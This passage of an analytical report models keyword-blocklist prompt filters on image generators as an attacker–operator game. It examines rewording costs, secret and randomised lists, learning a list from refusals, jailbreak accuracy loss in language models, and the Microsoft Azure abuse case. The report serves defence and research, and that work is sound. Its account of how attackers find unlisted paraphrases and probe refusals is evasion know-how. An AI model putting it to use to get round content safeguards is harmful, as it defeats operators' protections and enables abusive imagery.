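|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | e0 | 0 | 5 | Write e0 |
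| e0 | e1 | 1 | 4 | Write e1 |
| e0–e1 | e2 | 2 | 3 | Write e2 |
| e0–e2 | e3 | 4 | 1 | Write e3 |
| e0–e3 | e4 | 7 | −2 | Give up |

The first three entries reduce the attacker's payoff from 5 to 1, but only the fourth stops the attack. The smaller payoff doesn't help the operator, because the operator's utility in the model depends only on the verdict and the true class. A poor forbidden picture therefore counts against the operator as much as a good one.

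The list e0–e3 works even though it is fixed, the attacker can read it, and it is incomplete. A prompt with e4 or e5 would pass, but this attacker has no reason to send one. (An attacker with an evasion gain of 8 would write e4.)

A longer list is not necessarily stronger. A list of e0, e1, e2, e4 and e5 has more entries than a list of e0–e3, but it stops nobody because the attacker writes e3. To stop an attacker with a gain of 5, the list must contain every expression that costs less than 5. Entries beyond those make no difference to that attacker.

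*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) contains a similar example that uses a number instead of an expression. If nobody could manipulate the number, the best rule would be to accept everyone at 50 or above. When people can raise their numbers, but only so far, a published cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly. Like the list e0–e3, the higher cutoff works because the people it is meant to stop can't get far enough to pass it.

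### What would make the list lose by construction?

If a list is beaten by construction, it loses because of the kind of rule it is, whatever the operator puts on it. An argument for that conclusion needs five premises:

| Premise | Place in the 2004 model | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is fixed | Part of the set-up, within a round | The operator's practice |
| The attacker knows the filter | An assumption | What the operator reveals |
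| An unlisted equivalent always exists | Left open | Language |
| The equivalent is cheap enough | Left open, since W and ΔU_A are inputs | Language and the attacker's aims |
| The generator understands it | Outside the model | The generator |

The 2004 theory assumes the first two premises and supplies none of the last three.

To beat the filter, an attacker needs a usable equivalent that is not on the list. The model allows for changes that an attacker cannot make at all, as in the theorem about equilibria, so the club's filter wins if every substitute for "dog" is either listed or impossible to use.

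Dictionaries provide evidence that language nearly always offers another wording. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) turned four English dictionaries into networks, with arrows from each defining word to the words it helps define. They repeatedly removed words that defined nothing else until no such words were left. About a tenth of the words remained, and these were enough to define all the others. The smallest sets that could define all the other words made up about 1 percent of a dictionary, and every dictionary had a huge number of these sets.

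So a writer can replace almost any listed word with its definition, though this makes the prompt longer. English speakers could say "glee at another's misfortune" before they borrowed the German word "Schadenfreude". The operator can't easily respond by also listing the words used in definitions, because on average people use those words more often than the rest of the dictionary. Blocking them would block many innocent prompts.

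This evidence is limited because the analysis ignored word order and used only the most common meaning of each word, and because dictionary definitions are approximate. Dictionaries also leave out most people's names, and OpenAI added names of public figures to its blocklists.

The premise also isn't true of every possible list. If a filter matches letters inside words, a list of every letter in the alphabet leaves no unlisted equivalent of anything written in that alphabet, but it also blocks every prompt written in it. The premise is plausible only for lists that an operator could use in practice.

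The 2004 paper does not measure how much rewording a message hurts a spammer. Dalvi and colleagues chose both the penalty for using a synonym and the gain from evasion for their spam test, and the choice matters a good deal. At a penalty of one unit per synonym, a spammer with their gain of 20 still comes out ahead after replacing a dozen listed words, but with a gain of 1, replacing even one isn't worthwhile.

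Some features are hard for an attacker to replace. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they designed the costs to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. A message meant to get people to click a malware link is useless without the link. An image prompt could likewise contain an expression the attacker can't replace, if no other expression reliably produces what they want.

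In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) used harmless prompts to measure something close to how much worse the output gets when an attacker uses a synonym. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by one dialect word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". They kept a pair only if two speakers of the dialect agreed that the meanings matched and the dialect version was unambiguous. They then ran both versions through image and video generators and asked people how well the results fitted the scene.

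In short prompts, a dialect word lowered image generators' ratings by 20 to 39 percent, depending on the generator. In longer prompts the drop was 7 to 25 percent, probably because the other words provided context for the unfamiliar one. The drop depended even more on the choice of word. On an automatic measure, British words in short prompts lowered image scores by 4 to 11 percent and Indian English words by 23 to 47 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that the drops were related to how often the words appear in training data.

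These percentages are not values of W. An average drop of 20 percent could mean that every picture got slightly worse or that a fifth of them failed entirely, and an attacker who can retry may need only one success. The test also used regional words, and a synonym in general use would presumably cause a smaller drop. Still, the test shows that two expressions with exactly the same meaning can have very different costs, which a paraphrase set by itself doesn't reveal.

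**The reworded prompt must still work on the generator.** People read spam, and they are good at recognizing synonyms. A reworded prompt goes to an image generator, and it is worthless to the attacker if it passes the filter but doesn't produce the intended image. The model represents this failure as a high modification cost, so this premise overlaps with the premise that modification costs are low. It deserves separate treatment because it can change whenever the operator installs a new generator, even if the language and the list stay the same.

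*EruDiff* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit prompts, which describe what should be visible, from implicit prompts, which require knowledge to interpret. For example, "Albert Einstein's favourite musical instrument" is an implicit prompt for a violin. The paper finds that generators handle implicit prompts much worse, and suggests that this is because training captions mostly describe how things look.

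*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures met 69.3 percent of the requirements in prompts that only needed more detail, and 37.7 percent in prompts whose content the model had to infer. The two kinds of prompt came from different benchmarks, so inference may not account for the whole difference. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, the shares rose to 72.1 and 50.8 percent.

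Stronger systems do better. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports scores on WISE, which tests whether generators can apply cultural and scientific knowledge. Qwen-Image, an open model, scored 0.62 by itself and at least 0.83 with rewritten prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.80.

A fixed list can grow weaker even if neither the list nor the attacker changes, because a generator that interprets prompts better lowers modification costs. If a new generator interprets e4 well enough to reduce its cost from 7 to 4, the attacker with a gain of 5, whom the list e0–e3 used to stop, now writes e4.

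Rewriting could also help the operator. A rewriter that makes an indirect request explicit may put a listed word back into the prompt, and a filter that checks the rewritten text would then catch it. But Abdulrahman and colleagues train the text encoder itself to supply the implied content, so the prompt isn't rewritten when the system is in use and the filter has no new text to check. Their method recovers 41 percent of the rewriter's gain on prompts that require inference.

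The 2004 theory therefore shows only that the list loses if the last three premises hold for the attacker and idea in question. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering the prompts and responses of language models faces significant computational barriers. That result applies to filters in general, so it does not show that word lists are worse than other kinds.

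### Is being fixed the flaw?

Being fixed while the attacker adapts is not enough alone to explain the filter's weakness, because the adversary-aware classifier is also fixed within a round. Its advantage over plain naive Bayes comes from anticipating the attacker's response.

An operator who commits to a rule in public is the first mover in a Stackelberg game. Hardt and colleagues define the best such rule as the one that is most accurate after everyone has responded to it. That rule is fixed and public, and it can still be good. For costs that depend in a simple way on where an applicant starts and ends up, they give an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even finding a reasonable approximation is NP-hard. The six-expression example is easy only because it has one idea and one attacker.

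*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of commitment with another aim an operator might have. A rule is performatively optimal if it does best once people have responded to it, as in a Stackelberg game. It is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data produces the same rule. Stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. An operator who has reached either kind of rule can leave it in place as long as costs and gains stay the same.

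### An attacker who anticipates the improved filter

Suppose the original list contains only e0. The attacker's best response is e1, so an operator who foresees this lists e1 as well. The one-round analysis ends here, with the attacker blocked. But an attacker who expects the longer list writes e2 from the start, which that list doesn't block.

Dalvi and colleagues knew about this gap. Their first item for future work was to find the attacker's best strategy against the aware classifier, then the operator's best strategy against that, and so on indefinitely. They said a key open question was how far anyone could do this analytically.

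For the six expressions, the sequence soon ends. An operator who thinks further ahead lists e2 and then e3, after which the attacker would have to give up 7 to gain 5, so anticipating the operator's next move no longer helps. The outcome depends on how many expressions would give the attacker a net gain. If there are four, the operator can list them all. If there are practically unlimited rewordings of this kind, every list leaves one out, and an attacker who knows the list can always find it. The dictionary evidence suggests that the number of possible rewordings is enormous, but it doesn't show how many of them would give the attacker a net gain.

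The sequence may also fail to end if the operator deletes old entries. As long as the operator only adds to the list, the attacker's easiest remaining option can become harder but never easier. The retraining method in Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 paper similarly keeps every evasion it finds. It adds the messages that evade the current classifier to the training data, trains a new classifier, and repeats this until no new evasions turn up. In their experiments, it usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

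Suppose instead that the operator deletes entries that attackers seem to have abandoned, perhaps to reduce false positives. Once every attacker writes e2, the operator sees e0 only in innocent prompts and takes it off the list, and the attackers go back to e0. Words like "syntax" went through a similar cycle in the repeated spam game. More generally, Anagnostides and colleagues explain that repeated retraining on the latest data settles on a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to the rule, but can fail to settle if they respond more strongly. Just beyond that boundary, finding a stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution.

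An attacker who looks far enough ahead might also invent expressions that no operator could have listed. But a generator trained before a word was coined can't interpret it unless the rest of the prompt explains it. Although the new word is easy to type, its modification cost is likely to be high until a later generator is trained on it.

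## Must the attacker know the list, and does secrecy or randomness help?

The attacker in the six-expression example could read the list. Image services rarely publish their lists, so a real attacker has to learn from refusals. Lowd and Meek considered the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and worked out how much an attacker without it can learn by experiment.

### An attacker who can only ask

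Their attacker can submit any input and see the verdict, which is called a membership query, but can't look inside the classifier. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through. A cost function a(x) gives the cost of sending x instead of the ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier c is the lowest cost of any input that passes:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over every x that c lets through

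This is also the cost of a minimum cost camouflage for the attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model. That attacker can calculate the camouflage, while this one has to find it by sending queries.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if some method always finds a cheapest passing input without too many queries. "Too many" means more than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. They reached these results:

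- An attacker can learn a disjunction over n yes-or-no features exactly, with about n queries.
- Boolean formulas in general are not learnable under most cost functions of interest.
- For linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as desired.
- For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, an attacker can get within twice the minimal cost, provided that every change costs the same.

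The negative result comes from filters that let almost nothing through. For example, a filter might accept only two of all possible messages. An attacker who starts with the one they want less learns nothing from it about the other, and can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying every possible message. By contrast, a keyword filter accepts nearly everything. It is also a disjunction, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

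For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, working out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so the attacker may never understand the classifier fully. The attacker doesn't need full understanding to find a disguise that changes the input fairly little. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends this point to a wider family of classifiers. For some of them, copying the whole classifier would take exponentially many queries, but finding an input that passes with close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many.

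Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, both linear methods. The simulated attacker could change only words from a chosen vocabulary, and each change counted as one unit.

| Attacker's vocabulary | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
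| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

In each of these tests, at least half the disguises needed at most 17 percent more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50 percent more. But the method failed to get started in 16 percent of the runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent of those against maximum entropy, which the table excludes. The query counts are also very high for someone typing prompts by hand. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

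### Copying a filter from its past decisions

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved more generally that if the operator can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker who sees many of the classifier's verdicts can efficiently copy it, as accurately as desired.

The operator wants a classifier that matches the truth, but no classifier of the chosen kind may do so perfectly. The attacker only wants one that matches the operator's verdicts, and the operator's own classifier is of that kind and matches them perfectly. So the attacker can run the operator's learning method on those verdicts and expect it to work at least as well. In tests on Enron email, the better of two learning methods was also easier to copy.

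A handwritten word list doesn't have to be learned from examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the result on disjunctions leads to a similar conclusion. The theorem also guarantees the copy's accuracy only on average, over inputs like those the attacker has seen. If a listed word almost never appears in ordinary prompts, a copy could miss it and still be nearly perfect by this measure, even though the attacker may care about precisely that word.

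### Choosing between two filters at random

An attacker can't fully copy a filter that keeps changing at random. Suppose the operator has two classifiers and uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise, drawing afresh for each input. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree. Vorobeychik and Li show that the attacker's best copy is then wrong on a share of inputs equal to

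Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half. They then ask which p the operator should choose. If the attacker crafts a single input to get past one of the two classifiers, the operator should choose between them evenly, even if one is much more accurate than the other. If the attacker tampers with many inputs indiscriminately, the operator should usually just use the more accurate one. Intermediate mixtures are seldom best.

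Even choosing between two classifiers at random may not help much. An attack prepared for one classifier succeeds if the operator uses that one, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the operator uses the other, where Δ is the probability that the two disagree. If each is used half the time, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if their error rates are 3 and 5 percent, Δ is at most 8 percent and the attack still works at least 96 percent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li reach the odd conclusion that the more accurate the two classifiers are initially, the worse they do after a targeted attack.

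Word lists might avoid this problem. The calculation assumes that the two filters disagree about the attacker's inputs as often as about ordinary ones. If the cat club divided the rarer paraphrases of "dog" between two lists, the lists would agree on nearly every ordinary prompt but disagree on many of the attacker's prompts.

### Random thresholds

The operator can also choose at random among more than two classifiers. In the equilibria of Dritsoula and colleagues, the operator draws a random threshold and flags attacks whose reward to the attacker reaches it. More rewarding attacks are therefore more likely to get caught, and the probabilities are such that the attacker gains nothing by switching among the attacks in use. A predictable threshold usually wouldn't be stable, because the attacker would move just below it and the operator would then want to lower it.

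In their model, attackers keep their reward even when detected. They warn that this fits the maker of a malicious app, who has already collected money by the time the store removes it, but not a spammer whose message nobody sees. A prompt blocked before the generator runs is more like the spam. Still, random thresholds can work on prompts if modifying the prompt reduces the attacker's payoff on every try, whether or not the prompt passes, as in the 2004 model.

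In the example of the six expressions, with an evasion gain of 5, an expression with cost W is not worth writing if the filter blocks it with probability above 1 − W/5.

| Expression | Cost | Blocking rate at which the attacker breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| e0 | 0 | 100% |
| e1 | 1 | 80% |
| e2 | 2 | 60% |
| e3 | 4 | 20% |
| e4, e5 | 7, 12 | 0% |

The operator can produce these rates by randomly drawing one of four lists for each prompt: e0 alone 20 percent of the time, e0–e1 20 percent, e0–e2 40 percent, and e0–e3 20 percent. The attacker then has no expected profit from any expression, and would expect a loss from writing e1, e2 or e3 if their rates were slightly higher.

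The fixed list e0–e3 also stops this attacker, but it blocks more innocent prompts. If each of the four expressions appears in 10 innocent prompts a day, the fixed list blocks 40 a day and the random lists block 26 on average. Randomness helps the operator here by reducing false positives. The operator can announce the probabilities, because the scheme doesn't depend on hiding them.

To set the rates, however, the operator needs to know the attacker's costs and gain. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) drop the assumption that the operator knows what the attacker wants. They find that a small family of threshold rules is still enough to describe every equilibrium.

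Retries are a worse problem for the scheme. An attacker who has written e1 may be able to resend it with a click. If the filter blocks it 80 percent of the time and the attacker can keep retrying, it gets through in five tries on average. The operator could instead draw one list per account and keep it, but then each attacker faces a fixed secret list and can learn it.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared randomness and secrecy directly by simulating people who alter their features to get a favourable classification, using data on houses, loans and credit card fraud. When the difficulty of altering features most favoured randomness, an even mixture of two decision trees was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The advantage disappeared when features were very easy or very hard to alter, and using more than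 two trees added little.

They also tested a single tree that the operator kept secret, which at first did at least as well as the mixture. But when people shared their verdicts, the secret tree lost its advantage on the fraud data within 100 observations, even though 5 percent of the shared reports were wrong. The mixture kept its advantage after everyone knew what was in it. The simulation used tables of numbers rather than prompts, and the people in it had a set of candidate trees to choose from, so the figure of 100 doesn't transfer to word lists. A mixture of word lists would probably still do better than a single secret list when attackers talk to one another, unless they can retry without penalty.

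### A secret word list

To measure how much an attacker loses by not seeing the list, suppose the list is equally likely to be e0, e0–e1, e0–e2 or e0–e3. An attacker with a gain of 5 who can read it gets a picture in three of the four cases and gives up in the fourth.

If the list is secret and the attacker has only one try, e1 passes in one case out of four, e2 in two and e3 in three. The expected payoffs are 5/4 − 1 = 0.25 for e1, 5/2 − 2 = 0.5 for e2, and 15/4 − 4 = −0.25 for e3. The attacker writes e2 and gets a picture half the time, so secrecy reduces the leak from 75 to 50 percent. With enough free tries, though, the attacker finds the same expression as someone who had read the list, and the leak returns to 75 percent.

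An attack guaranteed to succeed in n queries is less of a threat when n is huge. A filter's list may include phrases as well as single words, and the 23,000 words in the spam test can form more than 500 million two-word phrases. The attacker also may not know what counts as a feature, for example whether the filter matches letters inside longer words. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when an attacker can work this out.

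But only an attacker who wants the whole list has to search the whole vocabulary. An attacker who wants one picture needs to know only about the few expressions they would be willing to use to produce it. In the six-expression example there are four, however many other words the list contains. A large vocabulary therefore hides most of the list but does little to protect any particular idea on it.

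Withholding the reason for a refusal lengthens the attacker's work by only a modest factor. Lowd and Meek's theorems already cover this case, because their attacker learns only whether each input was blocked. If a single listed word caused the refusal of a 20-word prompt, the attacker has at most 20 words to check.

Journalists have inferred part of a rule this way. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Microsoft's image generator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar", "Aurelius" and the names of several emperors who were more violent. The reason for the blocks was much less clear than which names were blocked, and the article's guesses ranged from a famous painting of Caesar's murder to a surge of requests inspired by a meme.

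Some services give reasons for blocking a request. Google Cloud tells developers who use its image generator which category of harm a filter detected, and its codes usually distinguish a blocked prompt from a blocked picture. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* has a separate code for prompts blocked for containing terms on a blocklist. These codes help honest developers fix their products, but they would also help an attacker.

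When a service also runs classifiers on the prompt and the image, a refusal is weak evidence about the word list. An attacker might abandon a rewording that got past the list because the image check rejected the result. This protects the list more than the service, since the attacker wants a prompt that passes every check and doesn't care which one caused a failure. Random errors in the verdicts slow the attacker's learning, but an attacker who can resubmit a prompt can average them out.

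**Limited queries.** All the query results above assume that the attacker can keep sending queries. Nelson and colleagues also ignore the need for stealth, though they admit that starting from the desired message makes the aim of the queries easier to guess. Midjourney's refusals do something to discourage repeated attempts. PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump* describes a test in which the first blocked prompt produced the message "Banned Prompt Detected" and the second triggered an abuse alert. If refusals can lead to the loss of an account, the attacker may stop before finding a wording that passes. A limit on each account is less effective against attackers who share what they learn.

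### When secrecy backfires

Hiding the rule can also hurt the operator. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate with a hidden classifier minus the error rate with a public one. It gives a condition under which this difference is positive, so the operator would make fewer errors by publishing the classifier.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, the operator makes many times more mistakes than with a public rule. One factor in that increase is the largest number of different originals that people could turn into the same input. The operator also has less to learn from, because people who are guessing may alter their input even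 when no change would get it past the rule. With a public rule, they would leave it alone and the operator would see the original. Since this is a worst-case result for an operator who learns from mistakes and uses no randomness, it is more a warning about frequently revised lists than a forecast.

Keeping a word list secret also makes it harder for honest users to reword a blocked prompt. The dentist who asks for a canine tooth could write "the pointed tooth next to the incisors" if the service identified "canine" as the problem. The 2004 model omits this harm because its innocent users never change their inputs. Secrecy may therefore harm honest users, who don't expect to have to experiment, more than attackers, who do.

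The operator can also reveal part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the operator publishes a range of possible classifiers and privately chooses one, while a regulator limits how vague the range may be. An image service could announce that it blocks the names of politicians without saying which names. That would explain most refusals to honest users, but attackers would still have to find the gaps in the list.

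### When delay is worth having

Secrecy mostly delays the attacker. How much the delay helps depends on how soon the operator changes the list and whether the change makes the attacker's knowledge useless. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to defeat today's classifier would help tomorrow. Retraining a spam filter can change the weight of every word at once, but updating a word list affects only the entries added or removed. A rewording that passed last week therefore still passes unless the operator has since listed it.

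Suppose attackers need two days to find a new wording, and each weekly update blocks every wording they have found so far. The list then stops them for two days out of seven. If the updates instead add words from the news but miss the rewordings in circulation, attackers can keep using those rewordings, and secrecy provides only the initial two-day delay. The Chinese standard requires weekly updates, but an operator can meet that requirement with either kind of update.

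Delaying an attacker is more useful when the harm can only happen before a certain date. In March 2024, Midjourney blocked a request for a picture of Trump and Biden shaking hands, and its founder described the restriction as a temporary measure for the election season. A fake picture that appears after the vote can't influence it, so a filter that works until then achieves most of what the company wanted. But the election was almost eight months away, and so many users could compare refusals that secrecy alone was unlikely to last that long.

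## What changes when rewording is costly to the attacker?

A secret list costs the attacker time and failed attempts, and a rewording can have other costs too. Together these costs determine whether evasion is still worth the gain. They come from several sources:

| Source of cost | Does it depend on the wording? | When does the attacker pay? | How can the operator raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | Yes | With every picture | List the better paraphrases |
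| Effort and search | Yes | Once for each new wording | Hide the list or change it |
| Fees and usage limits | No | On every attempt | Raise prices or lower limits |
| Risk of losing the account | Only if the wording attracts attention | On every attempt the operator notices | Suspend accounts and make them hard to replace |
| Legal risk | Hardly | On every use or sale | Sue, or report people to the police |

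Fees, account risk and legal risk are hard to represent in the 2004 model because its attacker always sends something. A fee of 1 would apply to both the plain prompt and the reworded one, so it wouldn't affect the choice between them. But real attackers can also choose not to try, so W should include everything they lose by rewording a prompt instead of not trying.

### How much worse does the picture get?

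Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, provide a rough measure of semantic drift on harmless prompts. They collected 1,000 prompts that mostly avoid naming what the picture should show, such as "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day". They had a language model turn these into direct prompts, such as "carnation", and ran both versions through 20 image generators. The same language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1, mostly on whether they showed the right thing.

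| Generator | Indirect prompts | Direct prompts | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.35 | 0.71 | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 36% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 | 32% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 | 30% |
| BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.73 | 29% |

BAGEL can also write out its reasoning before it draws. With this reasoning, it scored 0.70 on the indirect prompts, nearly matching its score on the direct prompts without reasoning.

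The loss also depended on the subject. With indirect wording, Qwen-Image's score fell by 0.15 points on prompts about space and 0.40 on prompts about chemistry. A word list may therefore protect some ideas much better than others, even if it covers the same share of each paraphrase set.

These figures probably overstate the drift a careful attacker would face, because the prompts are riddles designed to test knowledge. An attacker would instead look for the indirect wording that the generator handles best.

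Drift persists in newer systems. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), a benchmark that checked pictures from 38 generators with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions, reports that even the best generators couldn't reliably infer things the prompt left unstated. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested newer generators, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, on scenes that contradict everyday facts. Scores were lower when the prompt only implied the expected result than when it described it.

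Researchers have measured a similar loss in language models that answer disguised requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and found that getting past the refusals cut accuracy by between almost nothing and 92 percent. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models lose less. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent. They advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. The size of the loss may differ for image generators, but BAGEL's results suggest that they could follow the same trend.

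### What does it cost to swap one word for another?

The cost of a disguise also depends on how one adds up its changes. Lowd and Meek used a formula based on the distance between two lists of features:

c(x′, x) = Σ a_i |x_i′ − x_i|

Here x_i is 1 if word i occurs in the original and 0 if it doesn't, x_i′ is defined the same way for the altered version, and a_i is the word's importance to the attacker. If every word has an importance of 1, replacing "dog" with "hound" in "a dog on a beach" costs 2, because the formula counts both the word removed and the word added. Deleting "dog" without replacing it costs only 1, although the picture would then be of an empty beach.

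In their 2014 paper, Li and Vorobeychik gave each word i an equivalence class F_i, which is much like a paraphrase set. Their formula is

c(x′, x) = Σ min a_i |x_j′ − x_i|

The sum still runs over every word i, but each minimum runs over the members j of F_i that the attacker has added or removed, and the term is zero if there are none. For the word "dog", the original has "dog" and the altered version has "hound", so the smallest difference is 1 − 1 = 0. For the word "hound", the original lacks "hound" and the altered version lacks "dog", so the difference is again 0. The sum is therefore 0 for the swap, but still 1 for deleting "dog".

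The choice of cost formula affects which attackers are predicted to give up. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker has a cost budget and sends the original message if the lowest-cost disguise found exceeds it. Suppose a message contains five listed words and the budget is 5. Under the older formula, swapping all five costs 10, so the attacker is predicted to give up. Under the newer formula, the swaps cost nothing and the disguised message gets through. An operator who used the older formula would think the filter much safer than it was.

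A cost of zero is reasonable for replacing "money" with "cash" in an email, but it is too low for many image prompts, because a generator may draw one synonym much better than another. Both formulas fail on the six expressions from the earlier example if each is a single word of importance 1. The expressions' modification costs are 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, but the older formula would assign every replacement for e0 a cost of 2, and the newer one would assign them all a cost of 0.

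If only e0 is on the list, an attacker with an evasion gain of 1.5 will write e1 at a cost of 1, although the older formula predicts that the attacker will give up. If the list runs from e0 to e3, an attacker with a gain of 5 will give up, although both formulas predict e4. To predict attacks on an image service, an operator needs a separate cost for each member of the class.

### Fees and penalties

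Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analyse an attacker who can decide not to attack. Each attempt costs O, which may include a fee to the provider. A successful attempt earns R₊ and a failed one incurs a penalty of R₋. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the expected payoff from each is

s × R₊ − (1 − s) × R₋ − O

and attacking is worthwhile only if

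s > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

Suppose a picture is worth 10 to the attacker and each attempt costs 1. Without a penalty, the attacker will try if more than 10 percent of attempts succeed. A penalty of 4 for each refusal raises that threshold to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

Samsinger and colleagues expected the threshold to be close to zero in practice, because most crimes of this kind went unpunished. In that case a rational attacker would attack whenever there was even a slight chance of success.

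Penalties for refusals also fail against an attacker who has read a fixed list and chooses a wording that always passes. Then s is 1 and the penalty never applies, however large it is.

Such penalties are more useful when the list is secret. In the earlier secret-list example, an attacker with a gain of 5 and one try did best by writing e2, which passed half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Any penalty above 1 for a refusal makes that payoff negative. The other expressions do no better, so the attacker does not attack.

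Some of these measures also affect honest users. A higher fee applies to everyone, and a penalty for refused prompts applies to anyone whose innocent prompts match the list. For example, a dentist who repeatedly requests images of canine teeth might look like a persistent attacker if "canine" is on the list.

### How Microsoft makes abuse costly

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, describes several of these costs. The service gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, including the DALL·E image generators. Customers must meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, provide accurate names and contact details, and pay for most Azure services.

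Microsoft also monitors how customers use the service. It normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its software checks how often and how severely a customer's use of them breaks the rules. Employees can review the cases the software flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension or termination.

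This monitoring covers outputs as well as prompts, so it can catch an attacker whose wording passed the filter. Unlike a penalty for refusals, it can therefore deter someone who has read the list.

The lawsuit also shows how attackers can avoid fees and the risk of suspension. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Both the fees and the risk would then have fallen on those customers, so the threat of suspension does little to deter attackers who use stolen accounts. Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024 and sued in December.

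Legal action can still reach attackers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a court let the company seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft then named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and began preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft says the action had a powerful deterrent effect, citing members of the group who discussed the case online and blamed one another. Their reactions show that the lawsuit alarmed people already involved, but not how many others it discouraged.

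The case is also weak evidence about the legal risk of rewording a prompt. Microsoft sued under federal laws on computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, and under Virginia law, but its account centres on stolen credentials and unauthorised access. Three of the accused users don't appear to have made any forbidden content. A paying customer who reworded a prompt might break the customer agreement, which forbids working around technical limitations, but that is a much smaller risk than a racketeering claim.

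### Fifty attackers

Each example so far has had one attacker with a single gain from evasion. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) treat every malicious message as a separate attacker who wants to stay close to that message. Attackers also differ in how badly they want to succeed.

Suppose 50 people know the list and want the picture that e0 describes. Twenty have an evasion gain of 1.5, 20 have a gain of 5, and 10 have a gain of 10. The table shows how many get through.

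| On the list | Cheapest unlisted cost | Gain of 1.5 | Gain of 5 | Gain of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e0 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| e0–e1 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| e0–e2 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| e0–e3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| e0–e4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding e1 to the list stops 20 people, but adding e2 stops nobody. An operator who judged each entry by its immediate effect might remove e2. That would be a mistake if the operator planned to add e3, because e3 stops nobody unless e2 is on the list too.

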